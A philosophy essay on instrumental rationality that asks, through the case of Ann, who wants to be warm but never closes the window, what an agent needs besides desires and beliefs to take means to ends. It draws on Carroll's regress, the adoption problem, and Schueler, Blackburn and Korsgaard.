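Ann never acquires instrumental desires, so it matters what they are. Someone who wants to be warm and believes that closing the window will make her warm ordinarily comes to want to close it. This second desire is instrumental because the first desire and the belief explain it. In Hume's example, a man wants to exercise because he wants to keep his health, and he wants to keep his health because sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain.

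In "Instrumental Desires, Instrumental Rationality" (2004), Smith argues that an instrumental desire is just the desire and belief that explain it "standing in a suitable relation", not a third state (quoted in Cox, *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, 2020). If Smith is right, Ann already has both components of a desire to close the window but lacks the relation between them. If we gave her D1 as well, she would have three components, and they would still not be related in the right way.

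But what is this relation? Cox examines an argument for Smith's view that concerns a woman named Jane. Necessarily, if Jane wants to keep her health, believes that exercise is a means to keeping it, and is fully rational, then she wants to exercise. The best explanation of this is supposedly that her desire to exercise consists in those other things. Cox replies that "fully rational" could mean two things:

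- **She conforms to the principles of rationality.** The claim about Jane is then true. But her desire to exercise is part of what makes her conform, so it cannot consist in her conforming. Similarly, paying one's taxes on time is part of what makes a person law-abiding, and does not consist in being law-abiding.
- **She is disposed to conform to them, and nothing prevents this.** The claim is then not strictly necessary. If someone has a disposition, the conditions that trigger it are present and there are no obstacles, the result follows at most by a law of nature.

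Cox suspects that Smith's talk of a suitable relation blurs the difference between triggering a disposition and the disposition producing a result. But Cox thinks a better argument for Smith's view is that instrumental desires come and go with the states that explain them. For example, if Jane is rational and wants to exercise only for her health, she will stop wanting to exercise when she stops caring about her health or learns that exercise does not improve it.

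We can understand Ann without settling this dispute. The means-end disposition may produce a new desire from an old desire and a belief, or it may join those two states into a complex that *is* the new desire. On either view, the disposition is not one of the states it works on. Cox's distinction is still useful, because "Ann is irrational" can also mean two things. It may mean only that she does not conform to a principle, or it may mean that she lacks a disposition, which would help explain why she does not conform.

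Explanations of action need a premise of the second kind. Donald Davidson, in work published in 1970, accepted the principle that if someone wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes himself free to do either, he will intentionally do *x* if he does either intentionally. Smith's counterexample is John, who wants to get muscly more than he wants anything else and is as sure as he is of anything that exercising would achieve this. If John is instrumentally irrational, he will not form a desire to exercise, and so he will not exercise. Carl Hempel, Smith reports, had already pointed out in 1961 that an explanation by desire and belief also requires the person to be rational. Hempel set out such explanations in a schema:

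1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X.
4. Therefore, A did X.

Let C be Ann's situation, including her desire and her belief, and let X be closing the window. The conclusion does not follow without the second line. It also does not follow if we replace that line with "A *wanted* to be a rational agent", because the third line is about agents who are rational, not agents who want to be. A desire with the right content therefore cannot replace the premise that A is rational.

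There is reason to doubt the whole schema. According to *Explaining the Explainers*, it is hard to see how it could explain why someone like Thomas Becket changed his way of life after becoming Archbishop of Canterbury. People can revise or reject the policies they try to follow, so they sometimes do improbable things. This is a problem for the third line, which is a claim about what *any* rational agent will do. Even if we weakened it to a claim about what rational agents usually do, we would still need the second line.

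Smith makes Hempel's condition more specific. John must have the capacity to combine his desires with his means-end beliefs, and he must exercise it on this occasion. Being good at forming beliefs from evidence is not enough. It isn't even necessary, since he can act on a belief however he came by it.

Smith also shows how this capacity could make a difference even when what John wants, believes and does is the same. Suppose John believes he could get muscly either by exercising a lot or by exercising less and taking pills, which would be quicker. He does not care how soon it happens, and he takes the pills. If he is fully instrumentally rational, he also has in reserve a desire simply to exercise, and he would have exercised if there had been no pills. But if he tends not to form instrumental desires when gratification is far off, we have no grounds for thinking that he would have exercised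 without the pills.

Someone might say that in the second case John has an extra desire for quick results. We could check this by asking whether he would pay more, or put up with a worse taste, for pills that worked a month sooner. If he wants quick results, he should be willing to give up something for them. If he merely fails to form instrumental desires when the reward is distant, we have no reason to expect him to give up anything.

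### Velleman's motive to act in accordance with reasons

Velleman's "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) provides the best case for saying that the tendency to take means could be a desire. Velleman is concerned that, on the standard account, a desire and a belief cause a person's behaviour, and the person herself seems to have no part in it. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the task as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He looks for a mental state that plays the part we ordinarily assign to the agent.

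When someone deliberates, she can step back from a motive such as anger and ask whether to act on it. Velleman thinks that the state he is looking for cannot be open to this kind of review, because she might then disown it, and because the agent is the one who does the reviewing. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever of her other motives seem to provide the strongest reasons. She cannot step back from this desire in the same way, because in asking whether to act on it she would already be looking for reasons.

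Suppose Ann acquires this desire. If it is an end she has to serve, it does no more for her than D1 did, and the regress starts again.

Velleman's desire could instead add its force to another motive directly, without Ann's having to look for a way to satisfy it, and the regress does not show that this is impossible. But as described, it would not help Ann either. It strengthens motives that already incline a person to do something, and her desire to be warm does not incline her to close the window at all. To get her up, it would have to connect her desire and her belief to closing the window, and do the same for soup when she was hungry, in which case it would include the means-end disposition.

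This is not an objection to Velleman's own use of the idea, because he wanted to know what makes behaviour a person's own doing and could assume that her motives already pushed her in some direction.

If a motive did include the means-end disposition, it would have a fair claim to be a desire. It would move Ann towards the window when she was cold and towards the stove when she was hungry, and it would stop doing so when she no longer had a reason to go. A drug, by contrast, might get her moving whatever the movement was supposed to be for. She might even feel the motive, as discomfort when she noticed that she was acting pointlessly. So the disposition could be a desire, provided that it moved her without her acting on it as an end. Another desire with the same content might leave her in her chair, as it did when she had to treat it as an end.

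Some philosophers think that a standing desire of this sort is part of being a rational agent, but May calls this contentious. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent among the workings of the mind and proposes that we recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. This would undermine Velleman's proposal, but a whole person can still have or lack the disposition to take the means to her ends.

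A more direct difficulty is that Velleman's desire is about reasons. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* argues against the view that people must regard their practical reasoning as providing a justification. The toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard may have no idea of a justification. If she takes a means without that idea, then a desire to act in accordance with reasons cannot be what gets everyone from ends to means, unless "acting in accordance with reasons" describes only what the desire does and not how she thinks of it.

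### What is verbal and what is psychological

Suppose two philosophers agree that Nora usually takes the means to her ends, that she does not do so by acting on a further end of taking them, and that Ann never takes any. They also agree about what Nora's tendency does and when it fails. If one calls the tendency a desire and the other does not, they disagree only about the word. They also disagree only about a word if they agree about everything Ann feels, notices and is disposed to do, but not about whether she "wants" to be warm.

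Whether Nora also has a desire to be someone who takes the means to her ends is a psychological question. One could test this by asking her to give up a free evening for an hour of dull training that would make her more reliable. Her willingness would be evidence of such a desire, although she might want the training only to avoid missing another flight.

Another psychological question is whether one mechanism produces all of a person's means-taking or each desire has its own tendency to produce action. Suppose Nora is exhausted one day and does not hand in the form, cook dinner or phone her sister, though she wants to do all three. This would suggest that the three actions depend on something in common. If she only ever neglected paperwork, the cause would more likely be something particular to paperwork. An investigator would also need to check that exhaustion had not weakened all her desires,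 perhaps by asking how much she still cared about the trip, the dinner and her sister.

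## What an agent needs besides desires and beliefs, and how it can be acquired

Suppose Ben is in the same cold room as Ann. He too wants to be warm and believes that closing the window will warm him, and he gets up and closes it. Giving Ann a desire to take the means to her ends, or any number of similar desires, would not get her out of her chair. Ben has the means-end disposition, but that term describes only what the disposition does. It might be just a tendency. Or Ben might be following a rule, or be aware that his situation supports closing the window, or have a commitment to combining his ends with the means to them. Each of these proposals fails if Ann could have the same thing and still not act on it, because the regress would then return.

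### A bare disposition

On the simplest account, Ben's desire to be warm and his belief about the window lead him to close it, much as a blow leads a glass to break. The regress does not start, because Ben does not have to apply his disposition or act on it as an end. In *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?*, Engel reaches the related conclusion, which he calls Humean, that no norm of reasoning or conduct can move anyone by itself. He does not conclude that such norms have no authority.

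Many dispositions, however, have nothing to do with reasoning. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, takes from Broome the case of a depressed person whose happy thoughts always bring on unhappy ones. It makes little sense to ask whether he has good grounds for moving from one to the other. She also retells a story about Roderick, who consoles himself on his deathbed with the thought that he solved a famous philosophical problem. When a visitor proves that he did not, Roderick falls into despair, which leads him to believe that his life was worthless. The bad news caused this belief, but he did not reach it by reasoning. Similarly, Ben's longing for warmth and his thought about the window might agitate him so much that he stumbled and knocked it shut, but he would not have closed it in order to get warm.

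A defender of the bare disposition can add the conditions that it apply to other means and respond to new information. Ben's tendency also covers stoves and coats, and it would no longer lead him to the window if he learned that the glass was broken. The depressed person's associations do not respond to information in this way. These conditions exclude many of the unwanted cases, but Pavese worries more generally that if reasoning is just some thoughts causing others, it is mysterious how anyone could be at fault in it. One reply is that we often assess tendencies by how well they serve the people who have them, as when we say that someone has a good memory or a poor sense of direction. But this does not explain why Ann's failure seemed irrational, since having a poor sense of direction is not.

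### Following a rule

Perhaps Ben follows the means-end rule, and Ann does not. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, distinguish two accounts of rule-following. On the first, a person follows a rule if she has an "appropriate" disposition to conform to it. This is the bare disposition again, except that it must be of an appropriate kind, which still has to be specified. On the second, she conforms because the rule guides her.

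A chess player who wants to castle may go through the conditions one by one: neither the king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, the king is not in check, and so on. She then infers that she may castle. If Ben follows the means-end rule in this way, he notes that he wants to be warm and that closing the window will warm him, and infers that, according to the rule, he should close it.

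The regress now returns in two places. First, Ben's inference is itself reasoning. If all reasoning consists in following rules, and following a rule always consists in inferring something from it, then he has to make another inference before he can make this one, and another before that. Boghossian and Wright conclude that we must give up one of those two claims. Second, even if Ben could finish, he would only have concluded what he should do according to the rule, and Ann can conclude that too. If Ben then closes the window in order to comply, he is taking a means to complying, which is the kind of thing we wanted to explain.

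Boghossian and Wright suggest that a rule can guide people without inference. A tennis player decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second. In the rush of the match he does so without working out each time what his plan requires. Someone with an overflowing inbox resolves to answer at once any email that needs an answer. Boghossian and Wright do not try to explain here how such guidance works, but they think we need some notion of it.

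Suppose that Ann could adopt a policy of taking the means to her ends, and that it guided her as the tennis player's plan guides him. She would then close the window because doing so was a means to getting warm. The regress does not rule this out, since it shows only that the policy could not work by being one more end for her to serve. But we would still want to know what lets the tennis player's plan guide him, since we can easily imagine Ann forming her policy and not carrying it out.

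A rule can also be part of how something is built. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, give the example of an old mechanical calculator, which adds by an algorithm that is built into its parts but not represented anywhere in it. They think the rules behind human skills, including skill in reasoning, are probably like this. Ben would then embody the means-end rule without consulting it, so there would be no regress. He would differ from someone whose behaviour merely happened to fit the rule, because something in him would produce the behaviour. Apart from that difference, this account is hard to distinguish from the bare disposition.

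Broome's position is harder to classify. According to Valaris's *Reasoning and Regress*, Broome describes reasoning as a conscious activity through which we can satisfy some requirements of rationality. But Broome also uses Carroll's regress to argue that a reasoner need not believe that her conclusion follows from her premises.

### Awareness of support

Valaris thinks this denial is a mistake. So does Marcus, who in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity* defends what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition. Under this condition, a person who makes an inference takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. Pavese extends the condition to practical reasoning, where the conclusion may be an intention. Ben would close the window because he takes his wish to be warm, and the effect of closing the window, to support doing so. He could be wrong about this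 support, which would help explain how his reasoning could be at fault.

Pavese traces the regress to four claims:

1. Reasoning requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion.
2. Reasoning is a process that starts from one's beliefs in the premises, goes through this taking, and ends in a belief in the conclusion.
3. The taking is a belief or something like one.
4. It contributes to the reasoning in the same way as a belief in a premise.

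If all four are true, the taking supplies a new premise. The person then has to take the enlarged set of premises to support her conclusion, which supplies another premise, and so on. Philosophers who think that inference is blind reject claim 1, while Pavese rejects claim 4. She thinks that the taking is part of the structure of the reasoning process and not one of its inputs, and concludes that people can't turn everything they take for granted in reasoning into a premise.

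Valaris objects to the idea that reasoning is a causal process. In his example, Mary reasons that a snake is venomous because it is an asp viper and asp vipers are venomous. Suppose she also believes that her conclusion follows. If this belief is another cause of her conclusion, it is in effect another premise. If it only enables her other beliefs to cause the conclusion, it is unclear why she needs it, because beliefs often cause other beliefs without such help. Valaris concludes that the belief is part of what Mary's reasoning consists in, not a cause of her conclusion.

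According to Marcus, we cannot stop the regress just by denying that the awareness is a premise. Suppose Ben has to be aware that the effect of closing the window supports closing it, because otherwise his desire and belief would move him blindly. Then, by the same argument, he has to be aware that *this* awareness supports closing it, or it too would move him blindly.

Marcus's solution starts from contradictions. Someone who understands "It is raining" and "It is not raining" and has both in mind together cannot believe both, and she does not need a further thought that they are incompatible. Marcus gives the example of an absent-minded professor who learns that her children's school has closed for the day. She fumes about losing a day of writing while she goes on packing their bags for school. She can hold contradictory beliefs only because she does not have them in mind together. Marcus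 thinks that understanding one's premises can, in the same way, fully account for one's ability to draw a conclusion from them. On his view, the first awareness already contains all the later ones. This somewhat resembles the self-referential premise that Simchen offered the Tortoise. *Bolzano’s Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles* (Kappes 2024) also uses self-referential propositions, against both Carroll's regress and a related one in Bernard Bolzano's work.

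This solution probably does not work for Ben and Ann. In a footnote, Marcus compares the Tortoise to an akratic person, who knows what she should do but does not do it. If ordinary people know no more than she does about what to do, then responding to that knowledge must involve more than having it. Ann's case suggests the same. She can fully understand that closing the window would warm her, keep this and her wish clearly in mind, and correctly predict that she will stay cold. These thoughts do not contradict one another. They might if she *intended* to be warm and if intending something involved believing that it will happen. But philosophers disagree about whether it does, and Ann's desire involves no such belief.

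Anyone who explains Ben's action by awareness therefore has to say whether Ann could have the same awareness and stay in her chair. If she could, giving it to her would do no more than giving her another desire. If she could not, because having the awareness includes being moved by it, there is no regress, but giving her the awareness also gives her the means-end disposition.

This may still be a good account of reflective reasoning. Valaris intends his account only for explicit, conscious reasoning. He points out that someone watching football may believe for good reasons that a team has scored without having reasoned about it in this explicit way. Much of what people do as a means to an end is probably closer to the football example. The toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard need not have considered whether anything supports dragging it.

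### A commitment to a combination

Brunero (2005) criticises Dreier's and Railton's accounts of how the regress relates to instrumental rationality and offers his own. In his view, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This commitment is about both the willing and the taking of means, and is not part of either.

Call willing the end E, taking the means M, and the commitment to combine them K. Suppose we think that Ann lacks K, so we add it to E, which she already has. She still has to get from E and K to M. But K was a commitment to combine only E with M, so she would need another commitment, K2, to combine E and K with M. If we added K2 as well, she would need K3, and so on. So K has to connect E and M without being a further element that needs connecting.

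One attraction of Brunero's account is that, unlike the means-end rule, it fits the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence. Under the rule, Ben ought to close the window. On Brunero's account, Ben is committed to a combination, and such a commitment can generally be kept in more than one way. He could keep his either by closing the window or by giving up the end of being warm.

Such a commitment might be a resolution to keep one's ends and actions together. Ann can make that resolution, but it gives her another end, which she can achieve only by closing the window or ceasing to aim at warmth. This is D1 again, her desire to comply with the means-end rule. The commitment might instead consist in her ends and actions reliably going together in the right way. She would then not have to act on it as an end, but it looks like the disposition or the tennis player's kind of policy. Brunero seems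 to be right that the missing element is not another of the things to be combined, but it is still unclear what has to be true of Ben for him to have it.

### How much the regress proves

Jan Willem Wieland (2013), in *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves*, follows up Brunero's paper by asking what arguments like Carroll's establish about rational requirements. He rejects two existing suggestions and defends a third. Corine Besson (2018), in *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, is more sceptical. She argues that the regress alone establishes nothing of substance about how knowing a logical principle is connected with reasoning by it, or more generally about how knowing a practical principle is connected with acting on it. Most philosophers who discuss the regress agree that it shows something important about these connections, but Besson argues that this requires further assumptions, which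 are substantive and contentious and which philosophers typically do not defend.

The proof that no added desire would get Ann to take the means rested on three assumptions about her, including that her failure was complete. We can stipulate these things about Ann, but we cannot infer anything about Ben from them. To conclude that Ben's knowledge of the means-end rule is a skill and not a grasp of some truth, we would have to assume that Ann could have any grasp of the truth that he has and not use it. Marcus denies the corresponding assumption about logic when he says that fully understanding the premises is enough for the inference. Besson's criticism therefore succeeds on this point, because the regress does not refute Marcus and we cannot use it to decide between rules, awareness and commitments.

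It also succeeds against an argument for logical expressivism, the view that knowing a principle such as modus ponens is a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises, rather than a cognitive state. The argument is that only this view can get us out of Carroll's regress. In *Logical expressivism and Carroll’s Regress*, Besson replies that this argument fails. Ann's case is a further reason to doubt it, because she has had favourable attitudes all along, including one towards taking the means to her ends, and they have not helped her. If a favourable attitude gets people to draw conclusions, it must do so in some way other than by setting them a goal.

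It remains true that nobody can first acquire the means-end disposition by acting on a desire to have it. This assumes only that acting on a desire as an end already exercises the disposition, which is nearly true by definition. Besson could reasonably reply that the conclusion is therefore not substantive. But it does refute the tempting proposal that all Ann lacks is one more desire.

Besson is not defending bare dispositions. In *Knowing how to reason logically*, she criticises Ryle, who took competence in logic to be a skill, partly to escape the regress. She thinks his account does not capture how ordinary reasoners might exercise their knowledge of logic.

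### The adoption problem

If Ben's advantage over Ann is a rule or a commitment, Ann might be able to acquire it by accepting it. Saul Kripke raised a similar question about logic at Princeton in 1974. He was arguing against W. V. Quine's view that we can revise logic on the basis of experience, as we revise a scientific theory. The argument became widely known through the work of Romina Padró (who now publishes as Romina Birman), who named it the adoption problem.

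In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) adapt a dialogue of Kripke's. A reasonable and cooperative man believes that all ravens are black, but he cannot see that anything follows about a particular raven. When somebody tells him that there is a raven in a closed box and asks whether it is black, he does not know. Somebody then teaches him universal instantiation, the principle that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He accepts it but still does not know whether the raven is black. To use the principle, he would have to infer from it that "All ravens are black" implies its instances. That inference is itself a step from a universal statement to an instance, and he cannot take such steps.

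Padró concludes that nobody can adopt certain basic principles, because someone who already infers in accordance with them does not need to adopt them, and someone who does not infer that way is unable to. Less basic principles do not raise this problem. In *Reasoned Change in Logic*, Chudnoff describes a novice who learns modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". She can apply it to a new case because she already reasons by universal instantiation and modus ponens.

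Fairbank and Hlobil present the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. To adopt a principle rationally is to start inferring in accordance with it because one has accepted it, having been unable to do so before.
2. To start in this way, one must first reason from the principle as a premise.
3. With some fundamental principles, this reasoning already uses the principle.
4. People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

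Philosophers have rejected each of them. Devitt and Roberts reject the first because they think acceptance can lead to a new practice through training. Chudnoff rejects the third because he thinks the mind can apply a general rule to a case without inferring anything. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) deny that the problem arises for the rules that matter in debates about revising logic. Others reject the fourth and accept that some principles cannot be adopted.

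Boghossian and Wright reject the second claim because they think rules can guide people without inference, but they find a new problem. The man in the dialogue partly understands "all", but not in a way that lets him move from a universal statement to its instances. The principle he accepts is about *all* universal statements. If he understands the principle in his old way, it cannot guide him to a new practice, and if he already understands "all" in the fuller way, he is only discovering a commitment he already had.

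### Whether accepting the means-end rule would help Ann

Suppose a friend tells Ann the means-end rule and she accepts it. Her logic is sound, so she can infer that the rule applies to warmth and windows and that, according to the rule, she should close this window. The man with the raven cannot draw even these conclusions. If Ann had to think about the rule *in order to* find out what it requires, she would already be taking a means, but people often draw an obvious conclusion without setting out to. So the third of Fairbank and Hlobil's claims is false of the means-end rule, because applying the rule in thought does not require taking the means to anything.

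Ann gets stuck one step later, when she has to act. If accepting the rule gives her the end of complying with it, she needs the means-end disposition to serve that end, which is a practical counterpart of the adoption problem. This problem does not arise if accepting the rule can move her directly, so it carries over only if we assume that acceptance leads to action by giving her an end. Boghossian and Wright's new problem does not seem to carry over, since Ann understands every word of the rule, unless understanding "ought" requires some tendency to do what one thinks one ought to do.

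Boghossian and Wright also ask why someone must be able to use a principle *before* accepting it. Perhaps accepting it could guide both their ordinary inferences and the inferences by which they apply it. The same question arises for Ann. Suppose she acquired D1 and the means-end disposition at the same moment. She could then close the window because of D1, even though she had no such disposition before. The regress allows this, since it rules out only her getting the disposition *by* acting on D1. We would still need to explain why the two arrived together, and D1 might play no part in that explanation.

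### Growth, habit and training

Padró's definition of adoption, as Devitt and Roberts quote it, requires that accepting the principle be the person's "sole reason and explanation" for inferring in accordance with it, which excludes training. They reply that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from instructions. Someone learning the Fosbury Flop, the backward style of high jump, starts with instructions about how to run up, plant the foot and arch the back. She practises until the movements are automatic, by which time she may have forgotten the instructions. They think someone could come to reason by a new rule in the same way, and that this would be rational because it is rational to train oneself to do something in a better way.

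Fairbank and Hlobil think the disagreement is partly about what makes such a change rational. Padró's side can ask how a change merely caused by acceptance differs from one caused by a pill or a blow to the head. The other side can answer that if a person had good reasons for accepting the principle, the change is rational however it then comes about.

Training would help the man with the raven more than it would help Ann. The high jumper practises in order to learn the flop, so she is taking a means to an end. The man could practise inferring for the same sort of reason, because only his logic is defective. Ann cannot set out to practise taking means, since practising in order to improve is itself taking a means. Nora, who neglected her passport form, can train herself because she takes the means to some of her ends.

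But people acquire many abilities without setting out to. Devitt and Roberts call this implicit learning and think children probably pick up some reasoning skills this way, by finding out what works. They also point out that our ancestors reasoned long before anyone formulated a principle of logic. Boghossian and Wright see no philosophical difficulty in a community just slipping into a way of inferring, and Fairbank and Hlobil note that those who press the adoption problem need not deny that people can learn to reason. A child can likewise come to take the means to her ends without setting out to learn how.

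How much practice could help Ann would depend on what she lacked. Chudnoff distinguishes the rules a person follows from the laws that govern how her mind works, whatever rules she accepts. He illustrates this with ACT-R, a psychological model in which a central system matches current goals and information to conditions for acting. When the model is subtracting one number from another and reaches a column whose upper digit is at least as large as the lower, it makes finding their difference its next goal, without first inferring that it should. According to research that Devitt and Roberts cite, practice can add particular condition-action pairs of this kind, such as one that gives 15 for 3 times 5. Practice might therefore help Ann if she lacked only some of these pairs, but not if she lacked whatever applies them to her goals.

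Suppose a helper tries anyway. He cannot start with the window, because to close it Ann would have to get up and cross the room, which already requires taking means to an end. Instead, he puts a heater's switch under her hand and moves her finger until she presses it herself whenever she is cold. This may be only a habit. He then tells her that the switch no longer works and that a cord beside her now turns on the heater. If she keeps pressing the switch, she has only the habit, but if she leaves it alone and pulls the cord, which she has never practised, she has begun to take means to an end. She did not acquire this ability by accepting a reason for having it, but presumably neither did Ben, and that is no objection to how he uses his.

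## Whether a belief about what one ought to do succeeds where a desire fails

Ann could not start taking the means to her ends by acting on a desire to take them, because she would have had to treat that desire as one more end. Perhaps she needs to believe that she ought to close the window. This belief gives her no new end, and people often do things simply because they think they ought to. But the belief might give her no new reason to close the window, or she might hold it and still stay in her chair. G. F. Schueler's 1995 dialogue in *Mind* raises both possibilities.

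### Mrs. Ganderhoot at the kerb

Schueler's narrator is on his way to the library and is about to cross a busy street. Old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has obviously been standing on the corner in the rain for some time, points out several facts about the situation. He accepts them all but does not help her across. She then gets him to agree to three more claims, one at a time:

- Other things being equal, he morally ought to help her.
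- Since there are no moral reasons against it, morality requires him to help her.
- All things considered, he ought to help her.

Before the second claim, she makes sure nobody across the street needs first aid, and before the third, that he would not make a fortune by crossing alone. She writes down each success on a pad. After agreeing to the third claim, he sprints across without her.

Mrs. Ganderhoot has to ask these questions because facts that support a conclusion may stop supporting it when we learn more. *Constructivism and particularism* gives the example of a bear called Teddy. Bears are dangerous, so we presume that Teddy is too, until we learn that he is old, tame and toothless. To draw such a conclusion, a person has to judge that nothing else relevant remains, and no general principle determines when she can stop looking. But the narrator has made this judgment too, since he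 agrees that nothing counts against helping.

Schueler thinks the three claims added to her argument might persuade the narrator if he had not noticed what the facts together show, but they give him no further reason to help. To say that he ought to help is to say that he has reason to, and he has reason to because of the facts she began with, such as the rain. Similarly, if two facts are overwhelming evidence that a bridge is unsafe, saying so does not add to the evidence.

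Suppose we deny this and count "he ought to help" as a further reason, although it is true only because of the original facts. We must then add it to the list of reasons. The longer list supports a new claim about what he ought to do. By the same argument, that claim is a further reason, so we must add it too, and the list is never complete.

The endlessness may not be the main problem. Suppose the reasons for an action have a weight of 10, the reasons against it have a weight of 8, and the fact that one has a reason always counts as a further reason a fifth as strong. The reasons for the action then total 10 + 2 + 0.4 + …, or 12.5, and the reasons against it total 8 + 1.6 + 0.32 + …, or 10. Both totals are finite, and their ratio is still five to four, so an infinite list of reasons need not be absurd. This list is flawed because it counts the same considerations over and over, which is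 why the additions make no difference to what the person should do.

Schueler's paper takes its title from his conclusion that "oughts" are not facts. The title can mislead, because he thinks many judgments about what people ought to do are plainly true, such as that you ought to doubt that your car will make it into town, given the sound of the engine. His argument supports the more limited claim that "he ought to help her" is not a further fact of the kind that Mrs. Ganderhoot started with, one that counts in favour of helping.

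The same goes for Ann. If anything gives her a reason to close the window, it is that closing it would warm her. The belief that she ought to close it might draw her attention to this fact if she had overlooked it, but we supposed that she had overlooked nothing.

Schueler also argues that the other possible failure can occur outside morality, and even outside action. Suppose the Tortoise had measured the two sides of the triangle and found one longer than the other. A and B would still entail Z, but it would be more reasonable for the Tortoise to reconsider A or B than to accept Z. Even when accepting a conclusion is the only reasonable thing to do, people sometimes don't, perhaps because it would ruin a favourite theory or a friend's reputation. Seeing that one ought to believe something does not guarantee that one will believe it. Schueler thinks that if it is puzzling how the thought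 "I ought to help her" could get anyone to help, it is equally puzzling how the thought "I ought to believe this" could get anyone to believe.

### Whether fact and reason can move the will

Simon Blackburn's "Practical Tortoise Raising", also published in *Mind* in 1995, applies this last puzzle to action. Blackburn asks whether facts and reason together can ever determine a person's will. He answers that they cannot, and that deliberation requires something else, which facts and reason do not control, to end in a decision.

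Ann's case makes this easy to believe. We can tell her that closing the window would warm her, that it is the best thing to do, and that a reasonable person would do it. She can agree each time and stay where she is. If we then tell her that reasonable people act on such considerations, she can agree with that too.

The missing element cannot be a desire that Ann must act on as an end, since the practical regress showed that she can have any number of those and not move. It could be a disposition to be moved. Blackburn would then be right that no list of facts will supply it, but no list of desires will supply it either. Ann's case therefore gives us no reason to think that the missing element is closer to a desire than to a belief.

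Blackburn's own view would make a belief about what one ought to do closer to a desire. As an expressivist, he thinks that people who call an action right or wrong are mainly expressing attitudes by which they hope to influence how they and others live, more than they are describing the action. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to close the window already has an attitude in favour of closing it, so she needs no further desire.

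Expressivists can call such judgments true. Many hold that saying "It is true that Ann ought to close the window" adds little to saying that she ought to close it. A reviewer of Blackburn's 2010 collection, which has the same title as the paper, argues in Times Higher Education that this fits uneasily with the rest of Blackburn's view. If we can explain how evaluative talk works without mentioning evaluative properties, it seems that he should deny that evaluative words refer to any. Whether he can resolve this tension matters little for Ann, who needs to be moved to act, whatever we call the judgment that moves her.

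Blackburn (2013), in *A Majestade da Razão*, describes two things about reasons that have impressed philosophers. Reasons seem to exist whether or not anyone notices them, and intending an end but failing over the means seems inescapably irrational. Someone can be irrational in this way without having a reason to take the means, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a certain button to do it. His attitudes would be more coherent if he intended to press it, but on many views he has no reason to, because his reasons depend on what is valuable and not on what he wants. So "I ought to take the means" might be a judgment about coherence or about reasons, and one may be true when the other is false.

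### Korsgaard's argument about maps

A realist about normative principles holds that there are facts about what people ought to do, and that they do not depend on anyone's thinking or choosing. The means-end principle is one such fact on this view, and a rational person knows and applies it. Christine Korsgaard argues that this view confuses knowledge with action. In a 2003 passage quoted in *Constructivism and particularism*, she compares knowledge to a map of the world. Acting well requires the ability to use the map, and "that ability cannot be given by another map". Marking the good destinations with little flags would not help, because a person would still have to know how to use the flagged map.

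Suppose it is a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, and Ann knows it. According to Korsgaard, as long as this is just a piece of knowledge, Ann needs a further norm to apply it in action, such as an obligation to do what she knows she ought to do. If that obligation is another fact for her to know, she needs a norm for applying it as well. Korsgaard returned to the point in *Self-Constitution* (2009). *Constructivism and particularism* reports her complaint there that "what Philosophy wants is always some piece of knowledge". If we treat the norms of practical rationality as pieces of knowledge, or as premises, they cannot do what we need them for.

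Immanuel Kant noticed a similar regress more than a century before Carroll. He called the ability to bring particular cases under rules "judgment", and argued that rules could not govern it, because a rule for applying rules would itself need applying. He concluded that judgment is a talent that "can be practiced only, and cannot be taught".

Korsgaard (2009) gives a more everyday illustration in *The Activity of Reason*. She thinks rational requirements govern the activity of thinking, and that being rational means following a requirement as an instruction, not just having attitudes that happen to fit it. She imagines a recipe by a chef who believes in wide-scope requirements. An ordinary recipe says to add a little salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms. This chef worries that the cook might have put in black olives by mistake, so the recipe says only that the cook should either add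 the salt or have put in olives earlier. Korsgaard says nobody could make dinner from such a recipe.

This is a little unfair to the chef. A cook who sees mushrooms in the pan and can no longer change them has only one way left to comply. But Ann could comply with a wide-scope requirement by ceasing to want or intend to be warm, so her belief in that requirement might not even imply that she should close the window. Even if we rewrote the requirement so that it required her to close the window, that would not get her to close it.

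The argument about maps relies on a distinction between knowing a principle and acting on it. The distinction seems right, but it is harder to see why it should count against realism in particular. Suppose there are no independent facts about what people ought to do, and people in some sense make the principles of practical reason for themselves, as Korsgaard believes. Ann would still have to apply the principles she had made. *Constructivism and particularism* raises a version of this problem against Korsgaard herself. She treats principles as provisionally universal, which means that we must be ready to revise them when we meet an exception. But we cannot use a principle to settle whether the case in front of us is an exception to it, so we have to judge this some other way.

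Korsgaard can reply that the principle describes what a person is doing in willing an end, and is not primarily something the person has and then applies. This reply depends on her account of willing, without which the regress does not show that realism is false. Hussain (2009), in *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, similarly holds that Korsgaard's claims about agency and the will are compatible with realism and with the expressivist's denial that normative judgments are beliefs.

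### The realist's reply

A realist can also reply that Korsgaard's further question makes no sense. Suppose Ann knows that she ought, all things considered, to close the window. If she then asks whether she ought to act on this fact, she already has her answer, because acting on it would just be closing the window. Someone who asks why she ought to do what she ought to do has not understood "ought", just as someone who agrees that 5 + 3 must equal 8 but asks for a further fact to show that it does has not understood "must".

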